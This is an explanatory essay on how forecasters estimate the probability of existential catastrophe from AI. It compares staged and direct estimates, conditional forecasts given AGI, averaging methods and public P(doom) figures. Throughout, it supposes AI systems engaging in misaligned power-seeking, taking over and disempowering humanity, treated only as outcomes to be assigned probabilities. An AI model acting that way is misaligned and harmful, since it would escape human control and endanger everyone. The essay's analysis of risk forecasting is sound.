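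Carlsmith's numbers don't fit the rule very well. When he reduced his six premises to three, his answer should have risen towards 12.5%, but it stayed at about 5%. The geometric mean of his premises fell from 61% to 36%, though he chose the shorter version's numbers with the longer one in mind. The rule fits the superforecasters worse. Their product was only 0.2%, mainly because they gave the last three premises 25%, 5% and 40%. If they had given each of those 50%, the product would have been about 5%. They were willing to use small numbers, though they may still have updated too little on the earlier premises.

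Carlsmith pointed out in the *Draft report* discussion that using fewer stages has its own risk, because an undivided estimate can hide how many things have to go right. An experienced forecaster in the discussion said that good forecasters often break questions into stages, though the longest chain he could remember using had four. He thought this helped because people overestimate the chance that something dramatic will happen. After an altercation between two countries, for example, they may estimate the probability of war without asking what would have to happen in between.

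Kaufman offers the conversion funnel as a case where multiplying stages works well. A business estimates what share of people will get through each step on the way to a purchase, then multiplies the shares to get the overall rate. This shows that the method itself is sound, but the business, unlike Carlsmith, can count how many of the people who reached one step went on to the next, so it can measure its conditional rates instead of having to imagine them.

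### Which side gets the conjunction?

Carlsmith also restated his argument as a list of ways for things to go well, and got a 95% chance of avoiding the catastrophe. Soares replied that this was the same calculation with the outcome reversed. Humanity avoids the catastrophe if any one of the six premises fails, so giving each premise a probability near 50% puts the chance of escape near 63 in 64.

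Soares argues that a real check would also write survival as a conjunction. For example, survival might require at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a research culture that handles alignment seriously and competently. Assigning these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% would give only a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares used the numbers to illustrate a style of argument and didn't endorse them.

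Carlsmith found this helpful but doubted that survival requires all three conditions. AGI might arrive within 20 years without killing everyone, and a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. The 22.5% is the chance that all three conditions hold, so it is an upper limit on the chance of survival only if each condition is necessary. If survival were certain with all three and had a 30% chance otherwise, the overall chance of survival would be 22.5% + 0.775 × 30%, or about 46%.

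Lifland made a similar complaint. He compared the problem to a board game in which a player aims for a winning position. For AI, that would be a state in which nobody is going to deploy a system that disempowers humanity. He thought Carlsmith's premises led people to consider whether a particular system would cause a disaster, when the harder task is to stop every developer, including new ones, from deploying such a system. High probabilities of failure might therefore be justified even though they feel overconfident. Carlsmith agreed that reaching a winning position was important, but he thought estimating the chance of a near-ideal future would raise too many other questions.

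Lifland's framing can mislead in the opposite direction. If each of twenty developers has an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster, the probability of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. But if they all use the same safety method, and it has a 10% chance of failing for everyone, the probability is 10%. Someone who lists many related ways for things to go wrong and treats them as independent will get an answer that is too high, for the same reason that the forecaster with two worldviews got one that was too low.

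Carlsmith's broader reply to Soares was that some claims really are conjunctive, and forecasters should multiply the probabilities of their parts. His example is a prediction that next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. He thinks a forecaster needs some skill in dividing an argument into its natural stages, and he considers three stages close to the minimum for his own: AI arrives, alignment is a real problem, and people fail to solve it. Soares agreed that some arguments are more conjunctive than others, but he thought that in this one survival was the more conjunctive outcome.

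### Comparing multiplied and direct estimates

Forecasters could test whether staged estimates are usually too low by answering many questions both in stages and directly, then comparing their answers with the results. In 2016, Kaufman asked for more examples of the method succeeding or failing. Estimates of AI risk can't be checked against results in this way, so the best available comparison is between staged and direct estimates from the same people.

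Soares tested this on his own estimate, which was 77% with three stages. He guessed that six stages would give less, then assigned them 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, for a product of 69%. The result was lower, as he had predicted, but he knew what he expected to find and was choosing numbers quickly, to the nearest five points. Changing the 90% to 95% would have given 73%.

Kokotajlo's gap is larger. His six probabilities multiply to 44%, but he stated 65% overall. Either the conditional probabilities he gave were lower than he believed, or his 65% included catastrophes in which some of the premises fail. Lifland's product matches his stated 30%.

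Good Judgment asked its superforecasters in a survey whether their multiplied probabilities differed significantly from the direct estimates they would have given, and in which direction. Carlsmith quotes the question in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* but gives no tally of the answers. The group's overall median of 1% is five times the product of its medians, as the critics would expect, but the previous section showed that a product of medians can be far from what a typical forecaster believes.

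Even a consistent gap wouldn't show which estimate to trust. A direct estimate may be higher because the forecaster has accounted for links between the stages or has forgotten how many stages there are.

The reviewers' answers also contain some evidence of a common factor. Eight people in the earlier table, including Carlsmith, gave separate numbers for each of the first five premises. For eight of the ten pairs of premises, people who gave a higher number to one tended to give a higher number to the other (a positive rank correlation). The strongest correlation is 0.8, between alignment difficulty and disempowerment. This may be because some people expect sudden jumps in AI abilities, which would make both more likely. But feasibility and trillion-dollar failures have a correlation of −0.5, largely because Wallace and the anonymous engineer gave nearly opposite answers.

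The ten correlations all come from the same very small sample of eight people, so they aren't ten separate pieces of evidence. The correlations also describe differences between people. If a pessimist and an optimist both conditioned perfectly on the earlier premises, their estimates would still be positively correlated, because one would give higher numbers than the other throughout.

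## The probability of catastrophe given AGI by a certain date

Many forecasters don't divide the path to catastrophe into six premises. They treat everything after the arrival of AGI as one step, which leaves an estimate with two factors:

P(AGI by 2070 and catastrophe) = P(AGI by 2070) × P(catastrophe | AGI by 2070).

In 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes to anyone who could change its mind about AI. It estimated that, given AGI by 2070, there was a 15% chance that humanity would go extinct or drastically curtail its future potential because it lost control of AGI. The fund offered $500,000 for an analysis that moved this figure to 7% or 35%, and $1.5 million for one that moved it below 3% or above 75%. Nick Beckstead, who worked at the fund, gave the numbers as fair betting odds, with no detailed model behind them. FTX then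 went bankrupt, and Beckstead warned that the prizes would probably never be paid.

Beckstead also gave 20% to AGI by 2043 and 60% to AGI by 2100, but the contest had no figure for 2070. He said his probability for each year was about twice as high at the start of the period as at the end. A linear decline of that size reproduces his 20% by 2043 and gives about 41% by 2070. Multiplying 41% by the 15% conditional probability gives about 6%. That is a lower bound on his overall risk, since AGI could also arrive after 2070. If he thought AGI between 2070 and 2100 would be equally dangerous, it would add nearly three percentage points.

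### Comparing the forecasts

Samotsvety (2022), a forecasting group, many of whose members have strong records on public forecasting sites, estimated a 38% chance of existential catastrophe given AGI by 2070. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's premises gave 6%, according to *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* The questions differed in what counted as a catastrophe and when it had to happen. The table also includes Carlsmith's estimate, assuming his first premise is true.

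| Forecast | Assumes | Cause of the catastrophe | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future Fund | AGI by 2070 | Loss of control of AGI | None | 15% |
| Samotsvety | AGI by 2070 | Any use or failure of AI | None | 38% |
| Superforecasters | AGI by 2070 | Out-of-control AGI | 2200 | 6% |
| Carlsmith | APS systems feasible by 2070 | Misaligned power-seeking | 2070 | 7.9% |

Samotsvety gave its estimates at the request of the FTX Foundation and used essentially the same definition of AGI as the Future Fund. Under this definition, AGI exists if, for any job a human can do, some computer program can do it for $25 an hour or less. Any AI that transforms the world to a comparable degree also counts, and the Future Fund specified that causing human extinction would automatically qualify. A system that destroyed humanity would therefore be AGI even if it could not do most jobs.

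Samotsvety's question is broader than the Future Fund's because it includes catastrophes in which people misuse AI that they control. This seems to explain only a small part of the difference. Future Matters, a newsletter about longtermism, reports that roughly four fifths of the group's AI risk came from AI takeover. That would put the probability of catastrophe from AI takeover, given AGI, at about 31%, still twice Beckstead's figure.

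The newsletter originally put the share at two thirds. It had taken the group's 25% probability of a misaligned takeover by 2100 and divided it by the 38%, but only the 38% was conditional on AGI. Eli Lifland, who had compiled the forecasts, pointed out the mistake. He divided the 25% by the group's 81% probability of transformative AI by 2100, which gave a 31% probability of takeover given such AI, and then compared that with the 38%. This comparison is still approximate, because the 31% is conditional on transformative AI by 2100 and the 38% on AGI by 2070.

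Individual forecasters disagreed more than the groups did. The answers from Samotsvety's eleven forecasters ranged from 4% to 98%. Before joining the group, five of the eleven had not been heavily involved in effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common, and their combined estimate was 23%. In 2023 Open Philanthropy ran a successor to the Future Fund's contest. *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) included a similar question about AGI by 2070, and the contest's panellists gave answers from about 5% to about 50%.

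The superforecasters also gave 40% to AGI by 2070, so their two factors multiply to 2.4%, compared with the 1% they gave to all six of Carlsmith's premises. The later deadline explains some of the difference, since AGI that arrives in 2060 has 140 years to cause a catastrophe by 2200 but only ten to cause one by 2070. The two-factor estimate also includes catastrophes that don't meet all of Carlsmith's premises. The superforecasters gave 80% to APS systems by 2070, twice the probability they gave to AGI. Carlsmith notes that these figures are compatible because the definitions differ, but questions whether the definitions differ enough to justify so large a gap.

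### When the condition makes little difference

Carlsmith's estimate of 5% is a third of Beckstead's 15%, but it rises to 7.9%, about half of Beckstead's figure, if we assume that APS systems will be feasible by 2070. Carlsmith could report either number without changing any of his beliefs. Bates makes the same point about the two estimates in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an entry in the Future Fund's contest, and adds that Carlsmith requires the catastrophe to happen by 2070, while the Future Fund doesn't.

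How much the condition matters depends on how likely AGI is. Let p be the probability of AGI by some date, c the probability of catastrophe if it arrives by then, and d the probability of catastrophe if it doesn't. By the law of total probability,

P(catastrophe) = p × c + (1 − p) × d.

As the probability of AGI by a certain date approaches 1, the overall probability of catastrophe by that date approaches the probability of catastrophe given AGI. Suppose someone assigns a 25% probability to a catastrophe by 2100 and 95% to AGI by then. At most five of those 25 percentage points can come from futures without AGI, so her probability of catastrophe given AGI must be between 20/95 and 25/95, or about 21% to 26%. If she assigned only 40% to AGI, her probability of catastrophe given AGI could be anywhere from 0% to 62.5%.

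In a survey from February 2026, taken before a summit on existential risk, 59 leaders and researchers in the field estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Their median was 25% and their mean 34%. The question didn't assume AGI, or even that AI would be the cause. The survey defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent expected a 50% chance of AGI by 2033, and nobody put that date later than 2045. Respondents weren't asked for the probability of AGI by 2100, but people who expect even odds by 2033 will mostly think it very likely by 2100, so assuming AGI would probably change their answers little.

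The survey's respondents had chosen to work on existential risk, and its question covered more kinds of catastrophe, so it doesn't show that concern has risen from 15% to 25% since 2022. Some respondents also disagreed about whether permanent disempowerment would be bad. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but thought there was a significant chance of disempowerment, which might still leave a good future.

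### Early and late AGI

"AGI by 2070" covers both AGI next year and AGI in 2069, which may carry very different risks. Suppose a forecaster thinks early AGI would bring a 30% risk of catastrophe and late AGI a 10% risk, because there would be more time to prepare. At first she gives early and late arrival a 40% chance each. Then AI advances faster than she expected, and she raises the chance of early arrival to 70% and lowers the chance of late arrival to 10%.

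| | Early AGI | Late AGI | AGI by 2070 | AGI by 2070 and catastrophe | Catastrophe given AGI by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40% | 40% | 80% | 0.4 × 30% + 0.4 × 10% = 16% | 16/80 = 20% |
| After | 70% | 10% | 80% | 0.7 × 30% + 0.1 × 10% = 22% | 22/80 = 27.5% |

Her probability of catastrophe given AGI by 2070 rises from 20% to 27.5%, although neither period has become more dangerous and her probability of AGI by 2070 is still 80%. The conditional probability is the average of the two periods' risks, weighted by how likely AGI is to arrive in each if it arrives by 2070. The earlier period now has seven eighths of the weight instead of half.

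This makes it risky to combine an old conditional estimate with a new forecast of when AGI will arrive. In Beckstead's 2022 numbers, about half of the probability of AGI by 2070 fell before 2043. Respondents to the 2026 survey would put a far larger share before that date. If someone who shares their timelines multiplies a new, higher probability of AGI by Beckstead's 15%, she is still using his weighting of early and late arrival. She should change the 15% too, unless she thinks the date doesn't affect the risk.

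The 10% estimate for late AGI also doesn't show what a deliberate delay would achieve, because conditioning on a late date is different from causing one. If governments held back systems that companies already knew how to build, the risk might be higher or lower than 10%.

### Averaging over possible worlds

The forecaster in that example averaged over two possible futures. Bates's essay reports a 1.6% risk given AGI, averaged over thousands of futures.

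Bates surveyed 42 readers of forums and a blog where AI risk is a common subject. They gave probabilities for six stages, similar to Carlsmith's but assuming that someone had invented AGI. The average answers ranged from 57% for AGI becoming powerful enough to disempower nearly everyone to 97% for strong incentives to build and use it. The six averages multiply to 18.7%, a little below the 23.2% that respondents gave on average when they estimated the whole risk directly.

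Bates then accounted for how widely the answers varied by using a computer that picked a respondent at random for each of the six stages and multiplied their answers. After 5,000 repetitions, just over half of the products were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. Low answers have more influence than high ones, because a single answer of 1% keeps the whole product at or below 1%. Bates treated each product as the level of risk in a world we might be living in and concluded that we probably live in a low-risk one.

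The 1.6% comes from taking the geometric mean of the odds. For two probabilities, this means converting each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), multiplying the odds, taking the square root, and converting the result back to a probability.

Several readers objected that a credence should be the arithmetic mean. If one of these worlds is ours and we don't know which, the law of total probability gives an average of their risks, weighted by how likely each world is. For Bates's 5,000 equally weighted worlds, that average is about 9.6%, six times the headline figure.

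The two means can differ by much more. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds, one with a 50% risk of catastrophe and one with a 0.01% risk. The arithmetic mean is 25%. The odds are 1 and 1/9,999, and their geometric mean is about 1/100, or a probability of about 1%. But among 200 such futures, 100 of each kind, about 50 would end in catastrophe, whereas a 1% risk would mean about two. The geometric mean also fails if any world has no risk. A forecaster who gave a 1% chance to a world with no risk and a 99% chance to one with a 90% risk would get zero. Bates avoided this problem by changing answers of 0% to 1% and answers of 100% to 99%.

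The choice would have mattered for the Future Fund's prizes, because 1.6% is below the 3% threshold for the largest prize and 9.6% is above the 7% threshold for the smaller one. Since the fund asked for fair betting odds, 9.6% is the relevant summary. If Bates's distribution were right, a bettor who charged 1.6 cents for tickets paying $1 in a catastrophe would expect to lose money.

The geometric mean of odds is better justified for combining several people's estimates of the same probability. Lifland used it this way for Samotsvety's forecasts, after dropping the highest and lowest answers. But each of those forecasters had already averaged over the worlds they considered possible, whereas each of Bates's products is supposed to represent a single possible world.

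Mixing answers from different people also lowers the result. Suppose Ann gives each of two stages a 10% probability and Ben gives each 90%. Multiplying each person's own answers gives 1% and 81%, with a mean of 41%. Drawing each stage from either person at random adds two mixed forecasts of 9% and reduces the mean to 25%. If Ann and Ben disagree because they have different views of how AI will develop, the mixed forecasts combine incompatible views and lose the links between stages. When Bates multiplied each respondent's own answers instead, the arithmetic mean was 17.3%. Mixing the answers reduced this to 9.6%, and replacing the arithmetic mean with the geometric mean reduced it further to 1.6%.

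Bates saw a case for the arithmetic mean but thought the spread mattered more than any average. In a reply to readers, he compared the problem to buying a house with a 10% yearly risk of an electrical fire. The buyer then learns that the risk is 50% if a certain bad electrician did the wiring and 1% otherwise. She can use the average to decide what insurance is worth, but the spread gives her a reason to find out who did the wiring. This is a good argument for research that could tell a high-risk world from a low-risk one, and it doesn't depend on the 1.6% figure. The essay later won a $25,000 third prize in Open Philanthropy's contest. Schukraft noted in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the judges did not endorse every argument and conclusion in the winning entries.

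### How people quote P(doom)

Public estimates are usually much less detailed. People often give them as a "P(doom)", an informal name for someone's probability of an existential catastrophe from AI. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, published in September 2026, lists 99.99% for the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, about 20% for Elon Musk, 10–25% for Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and 10–20% for the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. It gives no condition or end date for any of these estimates. It also says that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. Amodei's figure, for example, is for a "catastrophic outcome".

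Some people specify both the outcome and the period. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) says he means extinction caused by AI, and that in some circles a 30% chance within five years is not an extreme view. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade".

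Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger correctly but then changes the date, describing his estimate as a greater than 10% chance by 2030. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over a decade would be about 4% by the end of 2030, so the new date more than doubles his estimate for that period.

Harford (2026) argues in *The problem with P(doom)* that a useful forecast needs an objective measure and a deadline, though he concedes that waiting for the deadline is an unsatisfactory way to test a forecast of extinction. He describes a project in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of losses of different sizes, some small enough for people to observe and learn from. The forecasters put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050.

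These forecasts and Hubinger's have dates but don't assume AGI, so they can't be compared directly with the 15%, 38% or 6% above. Converting Hubinger's to a probability given AGI would also require a probability of AGI within the decade. If AI could not kill everyone without AGI, his "more than 10%" would mean more than 20% given AGI if the probability of AGI were 50%, and more than 11% if it were 90%.
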